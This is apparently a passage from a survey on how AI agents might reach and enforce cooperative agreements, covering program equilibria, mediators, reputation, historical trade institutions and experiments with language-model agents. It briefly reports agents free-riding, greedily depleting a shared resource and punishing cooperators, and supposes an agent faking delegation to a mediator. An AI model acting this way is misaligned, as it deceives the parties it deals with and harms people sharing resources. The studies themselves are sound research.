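In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. With the payoffs of the running game, hiring a flexible lawyer has the same results as delegating to the mediator. It is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses do it, they get (2, 2).

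The commitment folk theorem extends this result to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. It shows that conditional commitments can achieve any pair of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as the players could reach those payoffs with a shared lottery and each player gets at least as much as they could if the other tried to minimize their payoff. The commitments are voluntary because each player can instead choose an action directly, and the other's commitment cannot depend on which action that is.

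In the running game, either player can limit the other's payoff to 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers every point on the frontier that a voluntary bargain could reach, as well as all the outcomes between those points and (1, 1). It shows that efficient outcomes can be stable, but it doesn't show that players will choose one.

In some games, the commitments must also share a lottery. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If both give way, each gets 0. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. The best result that treats them equally is to choose the fighter by a coin flip, which gives each player 5 on average. But neither would trust a coin the other controls.

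The players can solve this by each secretly choosing heads or tails as part of their commitment. If the choices match, A fights and B gives way. If they differ, the roles are reversed. As long as one player chooses at random, each outcome has probability 1/2, whichever side the other picks. If a player submits any other commitment, the opponent fights, and that player gets at most 2.

### Programs that read each other

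A computer program can serve as a conditional commitment because other programs can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalised this idea in a model where each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

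For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that compares the text of the two players' programs, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit this program.

For other games, the program specifies what each player should do if all the texts match and how to punish each player who submits a different text. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on them. This works with any number of players. Every program has to stop and produce a definite action, so Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program.

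His programs can randomise, but only independently of each other. In the game of fighting or giving way, the best they can do while treating the players equally is for each to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each player 3.125, compared with 5 under the shared lottery.

A bigger problem is that the programs have to match exactly. If A's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect. Two programs that follow the same idea but come from different companies also defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls these equilibria "very brittle".

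One fix is for each program to run the other to see what it does. Programs that behave alike then get the same treatment, even if their code differs. But if A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that avoids this loop. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

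Two such programs always cooperate with each other. Their chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average. Every earlier program then copies that choice. A player who submits a program that always defects gets a payoff of 3 five percent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.10, compared with the 2 they would get by cooperating.

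Another repair is to have each program search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one. This seemingly circular search can succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if you can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, then you can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So the proof does exist, provided the programs search for long enough. The programs' texts can differ, but both programs must be simple enough for a proof to cover them.

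Even when players can read each other's programs perfectly, they may fail to agree on an outcome. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) describe two people whose AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each person prefers a different time slot, and they meet only if the assistants choose the same one. If each expects the other to submit a program that gives in to an insistent one, both submit programs that always insist on their own slot, and they never meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate a bad result. This is a form of safe Pareto improvement, a change in instructions that leaves no one worse off whatever the original outcome would have been.

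### What the players have to verify

A mediator needs the players' trust and must know which of them have really delegated. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an agent cannot pretend to delegate and then act on its own. In the running game, an agent that could do this would get 3 while the mediator cooperated for the other player.

Players who commit through programs need to know that the code they read is the code that will run. If B can replace its program after A's program has read it, B can show a cooperative program and run one that defects. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that precisely readable code is an idealisation, but they suggest real commitments that come close. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, could carry out transactions that depend on other parties' contracts. Countries could pass climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain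 certain terms.

Reading an LLM agent's source code would reveal little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters and on its user's instructions. Running a copy would be more informative, but the user would have to hand over the agent along with its instructions, which might include the highest price the agent may pay.

Conditional commitments alone don't remove the problem of private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to players with private information, but only for incentive-compatible outcomes, a restriction that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also imposes.

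The players can sometimes overcome this problem if each can verifiably disclose its information on condition that the other does something in return. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that this makes efficient outcomes possible in cases where unconditional disclosure does not. For example, a buyer's agent could prove the highest price its user would pay only to a seller's agent that has committed to splitting the gain equally. If it disclosed that limit first, the seller's agent could use it to demand a higher price.

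### Tests with AI agents

Ivanov and colleagues introduced mediators for agents that learn by trial and error. Their mediator learns alongside the agents and tries to raise the total payoff while still giving them a reason to delegate. The researchers used minimal mediators and noted that outcomes stable against deviations by groups would be hard to find, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially, from 1,023 with ten agents to more than a billion with 30.

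Such agents have to be built for a specific institution, whereas a language model can read the rules of a new one. Tewolde and colleagues could therefore have language models design the mediator themselves. Each model proposed a rule, the models voted, and they then played under the winning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, the proposed rules made joint delegation an equilibrium 80 to 89 percent of the time. The rate was about 22 percent lower in two games with more players or more actions.

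A vote helps because the group needs only one good proposal. The agents also have to use the mediator they choose, and the weaker models often didn't. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Across all games and models, mediation achieved about 70 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

Language models can also read and write code, so they could play program games (also called open-source games), in which the players' programs read each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) have studied models in this setting. Tewolde and colleagues left it for future work, so their results don't show whether such programs would do better or worse than a mediator.

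### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should start before the agents meet. People and firms choose which model to deploy, how to prompt it and which tools to give it, and the best choice depends on what the other side deploys. This choice is therefore itself a game, and it can have an inefficient equilibrium even if the agents bargain well.

In their example, two parties each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which slightly increases the joint gain but gives that party a larger share of it. The table shows three of the possible outcomes.

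| | First party | Second party | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap models with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models without the tool (equilibrium if a platform bans the tool) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

A ban on the tool produces the highest total of the three. But it leaves the second party 0.05 worse off than before, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, and that party would reject it if given the choice. A mediator that either party could refuse could achieve the middle outcome. It would deploy strong models without the tool if both parties delegated to it, and make the equilibrium choice for the delegating party if only one did. Each party would then gain by delegating, though the first would gain only 0.01.

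Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their approach to data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain. The data include the average payoffs for every pairing of 13 models in an alternating-offers game, across dozens of variants with different rules and information. If Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them and Alice's model makes the first offer, then in the only equilibrium Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their payoffs are about 0.047 and 0.026, for a total of 0.073.

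If a platform restricted both to a list of Gemini models that excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total would rise by about 11 percent. Including that model would create a second equilibrium in which both choose it and the total is lower than with no restriction, so a small mistake in the rule could make the institution harmful.

Their other mediator leaves every model available but uses small payments. It recommends a pair of models drawn at random from a chosen distribution and gives out vouchers if both sides follow the recommendation. This raises the total to 0.095, a gain of about 30 percent, or closer to 20 percent after subtracting the 0.0073 spent on vouchers.

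Both results were calculated from recorded payoffs, without testing a working mediator. The calculations assume that Alice and Bob know the average payoffs and will settle on an equilibrium. The models are several generations old, and newer ones could have quite different payoffs.

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can reduce innovation, remove an advantage one party now has, or harm model developers outside the bargain. For example, a platform that restricts its customers to one company's models also protects that company from competition. They suggest, as one safeguard, requiring a mediator to produce a Pareto improvement.

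## How do repetition, reputation and norms sustain agreements without an outside enforcer?

Most everyday cooperation happens without a mediator or a binding commitment. A shopkeeper lets a regular customer pay next week because the customer will want to come back, and a builder finishes a job properly because the neighbours will hear about it if the work is bad.

### Meeting the same partner again

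Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start. After each round, they play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Both follow grim trigger, a plan to cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round.

If both keep to the plan, each expects a total of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). If A defects now, A gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A gains 1 now by defecting but loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and the expected loss are equal.

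The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to a partner who defects. But it works only if each player can see what the other did and neither knows which round is the last. If both know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

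Under grim trigger, a single mistake also ends cooperation permanently. If each player defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, cooperation will more likely than not have ended within 35 rounds. The players can instead punish a defection with two rounds of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. A defector then loses δ + δ² in later rounds, so this milder punishment deters defection only if δ is at least 0.62.

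The folk theorem generalises this result. Suppose two players see each other's actions, and some feasible pair of average payoffs gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs.

Repetition makes efficient outcomes possible but doesn't rule out inefficient ones. In the running game, the theorem covers every feasible outcome that gives both players more than 1, much as the commitment folk theorem does. This includes (2, 2), but also (1.1, 1.1), which the players get if they cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the other nine. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

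Repetition can also support lopsided deals, but only if the players give future rounds more weight (a higher δ). Under the earlier rule, B may defect against a cooperating A in every fourth round, so A is most tempted to defect just before that round. If any breach ends cooperation for good, A keeps to the rule only if δ is at least about 0.77.

### When partners change

If A meets a stranger in every round and nobody knows A's past, A can cheat each time without losing any future cooperation. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can sometimes deter this without any records. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone they meet, and the cheating eventually reaches the person who started it. This threat works in small communities of patient people, but a single mistake can destroy cooperation throughout the community.

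Reputation helps a community punish the right person, but someone has to keep a record of past conduct, and everyone has to interpret it in the same way. Suppose C defected in the last round to help punish a partner who was a known cheat. If every defection counts against the player who made it, C loses good standing for punishing a cheat, and other players will avoid doing the same. Under a better rule, players lose their good standing only if they defect against someone who has it.

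People also need a reason to take part in the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma they have one, because anyone who expects a known cheat to defect does best by defecting too. It is harder to explain why a merchant would turn down a profitable deal with someone who has cheated others.

### The law merchant

In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how agreements could hold without an outside enforcer at the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, where merchants from distant cities met people they might never see again. In their model, a private judge, the "law merchant", keeps records and settles disputes but cannot force anyone to pay.

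With the payoffs of the running game, their system could work as follows. Before each deal, a trader can pay the judge 0.1 to learn whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. After the deal, a victim who enquired can pay 0.2 to complain, and the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim 1.5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the judgment as unpaid. Both parties defect if either has an unpaid judgment or failed to enquire.

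Each step is in the traders' own interest:

- Cheating gains a trader 1 but leads to a judgment of 1.5.
- A victim complains because 1.5 is more than 0.2.
- A trader who enquires gets 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 from an honest deal, compared with 1 if both defect.
- A cheat who refuses to pay loses 0.9 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if 0.9 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, which means that δ must be at least 0.625.

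If the judge sets the payment just above 1, the traders need a δ of only about 0.53. This is hardly more than two permanent partners need, even though no two traders ever have to meet again. Nobody has to remember the whole history of the market, because a list of unpaid judgments is enough. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the judge hears no cases and earns only the fees for enquiries. Milgrom and colleagues also consider corrupt judges, and the prospect of losing those fees can keep them honest.

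Historians disagree about how well this describes the real fairs. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue that the counts of Champagne and other public authorities ran the courts that merchants relied on. If so, the fairs had an outside enforcer.

### The Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century without an outside judge to enforce their agreements. We know about them from letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue. They employed each other as overseas agents, so an agent in Sicily could sell a merchant's goods, report a lower price and keep the difference.

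Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only each other and refused to hire anyone who had cheated any of them. In his model, even a merchant who lost nothing has a financial reason to join the boycott. An agent stays honest if future work is worth more than what they could steal today. A known cheat expects little future work, so a merchant would have to pay them more than other agents to keep them honest.

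In 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts and worked with outsiders. Greif replied that many of the court cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that the law played only a marginal role in keeping agents honest. The letters may never settle the question, because if the threat of a boycott worked, merchants would have had few boycotts to write about. Greif's model still shows that joining a boycott can be in each merchant's own interest, but it is weaker evidence that the threat of one kept Mediterranean trade going.

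### Talk and sanctions in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate influences that occur together in historical cases. In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published a study in which groups of eight shared a resource. In each round, participants divided their tokens between a safe investment and the resource, which paid less per token as the group invested more in it. In some sessions they could talk, in others they could pay a small fee to fine someone, and in others they could do both. The table shows the net return from the resource as a share of the maximum possible, for sessions where participants had 25 tokens per round.

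| | Before the cost of fines | After the cost of fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion left people worse off than having no institution, because the fees and fines exceeded the gain. Discussion helped a great deal even though nobody could enforce what the group agreed. Groups that discussed a plan and chose to have fines did best, since they rarely had to use them. However, only a few groups faced that choice, and those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

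Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) studied a public goods game, in which people choose how much to contribute to a common project. Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6. In half of the rounds, members could also pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing each member's contribution.

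Without punishment, contributions fell over time, and about half of the participants in fixed groups gave nothing in the last round. With punishment, more than 80 percent gave everything. If all players were self-interested, none would pay to punish in the last round, so by backward induction none would contribute in either condition. The option to punish also raised contributions two- to fourfold in groups that changed every round, where punishers would not benefit if offenders later gave more.

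People may choose to live under sanctions even if they avoid them at first. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. In one group, members could spend a token to reduce another member's holdings by 3 tokens or increase them by 1, while the other group had no sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but about 93 percent had joined it by the end. Its members then contributed almost everything, while contributions in the other group collapsed.

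### When punishment wastes the gains

In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, each act of punishment destroys 4 tokens, counting the punisher's cost. Punishment can therefore raise cooperation and still move the group away from the Pareto frontier. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) added costly punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that people cooperated more but earned no more on average, and that the people who earned the most punished the least.

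This result can change in longer games. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups with punishment earned less than groups without it over 10 rounds, but more over 50. In the 50-round games, groups paid most of the cost of punishing early on, and later the threat alone was usually enough to sustain cooperation.

People sometimes also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a game like Fehr and Gächter's in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens. The rules were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from differences among the participants, such as their ideas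 about who deserves punishment.

### Rules that communities enforce themselves

Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where boats used to fight over the best spots. The fishers drew up a list of spots far enough apart that nets would not interfere with each other. Every September they assign the spots by lot, and each day every boat moves to the next one, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Cheating is easy to detect because a fisher who has waited for a good spot will be there at dawn and notice an intruder.

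From cases like this, Ostrom drew eight principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most of the people under the rules can help change them.
- The users monitor the resource themselves, or the monitors answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- There is a cheap way to settle disputes.
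- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones at several levels.

Small first penalties make sense if some violations are mistakes, for the same reason that a limited punishment can work better than grim trigger. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found good support for the principles overall. But these are mostly case studies, which are better at showing which features go together with success than which ones cause it. Ostrom's communities also had some outside help, since the seventh principle depends on the government.

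Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked how people who enforce rules themselves can come to punish the same conduct. Suppose a wine seller can gain 3 by cheating one of two buyers, and loses 2 for each buyer who stays away for a season. One buyer's boycott won't deter the seller, but a joint boycott will. If one buyer thinks late delivery is a breach and the other objects only to spoiled wine, neither can count on the other to join a boycott.

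One solution is a classification institution, a shared source that sorts conduct into acceptable and punishable. It could be a court without police, a council of elders or custom. Buyers punish a seller by boycotting them. A buyer who has lost nothing this time may still join the boycott to show support for the arrangement, because they will want the other buyer's help later.

To coordinate people in this way, the classifications have to be clear, stable, general and neutral enough for everyone to predict them. Hadfield and Weingast note that these qualities, which make voluntary enforcement possible in their model, are much the same as those legal philosophers list as part of the rule of law.

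### AI agents on a shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource without an outside enforcer. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each gets 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

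Many of the 15 models did the latter. GPT-4o did best, but across this scenario and similar ones with a pasture and a river, it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 53 percent of runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results. All the models in the original study are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

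The researchers also let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33 percent, although in some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a similar test in which one greedy agent emptied the lake within two or three rounds and social pressure failed to stop it. When the agents could vote by majority to return an offender's catch to the lake, they did 2.7 to 4.3 times better, depending on the model family.

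In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents fishing from the same lake write their own laws as short computer programs and decide on each by majority vote. Eight models played five runs each under every condition. When there was enough fish for everyone, 52.5 percent of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds with no one starving, compared with 75 percent of groups with laws, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 0 percent without laws and 2.5 percent with them.

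In the scarce condition, a group could survive by removing a member, and agents often proposed this but seldom voted for it. Rehm gave agents versions of the same law and found that it received 8 percent of votes when a preview named the agent the law would remove at once, but 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A common treasury of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents voted to share it and no one had to leave.

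In these votes, unlike in Ostrom's communities, the simulation itself carries out every law and returns every confiscated catch, so no agent has to give up anything or risk revenge to enforce the rules. Both studies are therefore better evidence of how agents choose rules than of whether they would enforce them.

### Will AI agents punish?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave that job to the agents. They adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for groups of seven agents over 15 rounds, keeping the same prices for punishments and rewards. The table compares some of the models with the human participants.

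| | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The models that cooperated best relied almost entirely on rewards. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4, so even a few punishments can noticeably reduce the group's earnings. The Llama agents earned 47 tokens per round, but with the same contributions and no sanctions they would have earned about 51. The GPT-4o agents earned more than the Llama agents despite contributing less, and they never punished.

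Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less and were more likely to free-ride. The o1-mini agents often justified this by pointing out that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Tewolde and colleagues, who also tested repetition and reputation, found that recent models still consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning.

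When agents punish, they may punish the wrong behaviour. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Herrmann and colleagues' game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish raised contributions by about 12 tokens among people in the original data but slightly lowered them among the agents. At most sizes, the models punished high contributors.

Teo also tested whether the agents reason about the future as the theory assumes. They cooperated more when the game had a continuation probability than when it had a fixed length, as the theory predicts. But they did not defect in the last round, even when Teo told them it was the last. They seem to have recognised the type of game without working backwards from its end. By contrast, the models in a 25-model benchmark that Teo cites switched to defection in the final round. Teo's study is a working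 draft on one family of older models, so it doesn't show which pattern is more common today.

### Do the agents share a norm?

Agents that all contribute may share a norm or may just be copying each other. The difference matters if a newcomer arrives or conditions change. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to tell these cases apart by asking each agent what others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute. Twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. They came to agree on both answers, though more closely on what others do than on what they should do.

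Asking the question raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, perhaps because the agents saw their own answers when they made their next choice. The researchers also compared reputation and group discussion as ways to influence agents that gave too little. When agents could favour partners they rated highly, low contributors got worse ratings and weaker ties but hardly gave more in the next round. Group discussion had a much larger effect. The study tested four small models, so these results may not hold for others.

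Gupta, Zhong and colleagues made the task more realistic in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* by not telling agents how their actions translated into payoffs. Agents had to learn this from their own experience and from how others fared. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and they voted on a norm that each then interpreted for itself. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

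Such differences are one reason to test groups as well as individual agents. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents that behave well alone can still produce unsafe results when they share limited resources. The paper is a research agenda and includes no new experiments.

Hadfield has proposed that AI agents need "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. Researchers could measure it by placing an agent in an unfamiliar community and comparing its results with those of an agent that already knows what people there punish. Normative competence differs from compliance, because a competent agent could also learn which violations nobody notices. A measure of compliance would count all punishable acts, including those nobody noticed.

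Under this proposal, agents could look up how a community classifies an action before taking it, for example through a public service that draws on the decisions of human juries. They would also take part in enforcement. Suppose a retailer's agent is choosing among suppliers, one of which has ignored a court order. A human buyer might refuse to deal with that supplier. If agents replaced human buyers and considered only price and quality, suppliers would have less reason to obey the courts, even if the agents never broke a rule themselves.

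## How can agents settle which efficient outcome to choose?

In the earlier bargaining problem, A and B can reach any payoffs in the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 0), and get nothing if they disagree. Both know all of this, and a court will enforce any deal. Each sends an AI agent that submits a single demand. A's developer chose the Nash solution, so A's agent claims 8. B's developer preferred the egalitarian solution, so B's agent claims 4.8. If A gets 8, at most 4 remains for B, so the demands are incompatible and both get 0.

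Each agent followed a rule that economists have long defended and asked for its share of an efficient deal. If the developers had swapped rules, A's agent would have claimed 4.8 and B's 4. Both demands could have been met, but the outcome would have been inefficient, because A could have had 8 while B still got 4. With these two rules, the agents reach the frontier only if both follow the same one.

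*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for this problem, in which agents differ over the principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often settle such choices using clues unrelated to the payoffs. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. The booth is a focal point, an outcome each person expects the other to expect.

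Focal points can work even when interests conflict. In another of Schelling's questions, two players each named heads or tails. If both said heads, the first player won $3 and the second won $2. If both said tails, the first won $2 and the second won $3. If their answers differed, neither won anything. About 70 percent of the people in each role said heads, even though the second player would have earned more if both had said tails.

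Schelling's surveys were informal, and later experiments were less encouraging. In 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people easily matched on a prominent option when both would earn the same from it, but matched much less often when one would earn slightly more than the other.

In bargaining, equal splits, round numbers and precedents can all be focal. Hoffman and Spitzer's participants probably settled on $7 each, when theory predicted $13 and $1, because an equal split was focal. But A and B have at least two prominent candidates. The deal (4.8, 4.8) is equal, and (8, 4) has the highest total, so each side can sincerely believe that the deal it prefers is the obvious choice.

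Choosing an efficient outcome is easier when the game is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues point out that a fair coin flip between the two players' favourite outcomes then satisfies every impartial standard. In an asymmetric game, reasonable principles can favour different choices. Their example has two good outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) to the players. The first has the higher total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin flip between them maximises the product of the expected payoffs, as the Nash solution requires.

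### Commitments that collide

A bargainer can also gain power by giving up some of his own options. In a 1956 essay, Schelling described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding, public bet of $5,000 with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who would accept $16,000 has to take that price or lose the sale.

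The seller could make a similar bet, though, and if each bets before hearing about the other's bet, they lose a sale that both wanted. Crawford's 1982 model shows why rational bargainers would take this risk. In a simplified version, two players divide $100. Each can first try to commit to a demand of $80, and they split the money equally if neither is committed. An attempt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, because nobody knows in advance how much a player would lose by backing down. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets $80 and the other gets $20. If both succeed, they get nothing.

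If B doesn't try to commit, A expects $65 from trying and $50 from not trying. If B does try, A expects $37.50 from trying and $35 from not trying. Trying is better either way, so both try, and they reach an impasse a quarter of the time. Each averages $37.50 when they could have had $50 if neither had tried, so the choice of whether to try is a prisoner's dilemma.

Stronger commitments do not solve this. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds 90 percent of the time. A player who is sure the other will try now does better by not trying, but nothing determines which player should refrain. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each tries two-thirds of the time, and the chance of an impasse rises from 25 to 36 percent.

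AI agents could run into this problem if they can commit faster than they can check each other's commitments. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns what the other has done.

### A long future raises the stakes

Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

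Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and disagree about which of two rules to adopt. One rule gives A an average of 2.25 per round and B 1.5, and the other does the reverse. Until they agree, both defect and get 1. A player who holds out for one more round instead of giving in loses 0.5 in that round, but gains 0.75 in every later round if the other player then gives in.

If δ, the chance of another round, is 0.8, the players expect four more rounds and winning is worth 3, so holding out is worthwhile if the other side has more than a one in six chance of giving in. If δ is 0.98, they expect 49 more rounds, winning is worth almost 37, and a 1.4 percent chance that the other side gives in is enough. Both values of δ are high enough to enforce either rule, since the lopsided rule required about 0.77.

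Fearon models this stage as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede, though there is also an equilibrium in which one side concedes at once. Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any agreement, but they also have the most to gain by holding out for the one they prefer. Better courts or monitoring can also prolong the standoff, because they make the chosen terms last. The parties could lower the stakes by agreeing to reopen the terms after a few years, though they would then have to go through the bargaining again.

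### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents would clash over norms. Two of their games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems: a new coin game and a repeated version of the game with outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2).

In the new coin game, a red and a blue agent can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. Always doing this yields the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more. Each cooperation coin appears alongside a "disagreement coin" that one agent can take alone, so under a norm of equality, the disadvantaged agent can take some of these without retaliation.

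The experiments used two learning methods. One, called LOLA, takes account of how the other agent will learn. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, learns one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and a second to punish departures from the first. After training, each agent was paired with one it had not trained with. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, these new pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, new pairs with the same norm did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different norms did much worse.

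The table gives results for the tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the norms. The utilitarian norm maximises the total reward, and the equality norm subtracts a penalty from that total for unequal rewards.

| First agent | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent favours equality | Second agent accepts either |
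| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Favours equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent was utilitarian and the second favoured equality, they scored only 0.12, but they scored 0.92 with the norms swapped. This may be because, as in A and B's example, two agents clash if each has the norm that favours itself but make compatible claims if each has the norm that favours the other.

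The ordinary tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different norm for cheating and punished it. The adaptable agents, shown in the last row and column, first check whether their partner is following another norm on their own list. If so, they pick a norm from the list again at random instead of punishing the partner. Making just one agent adaptable raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

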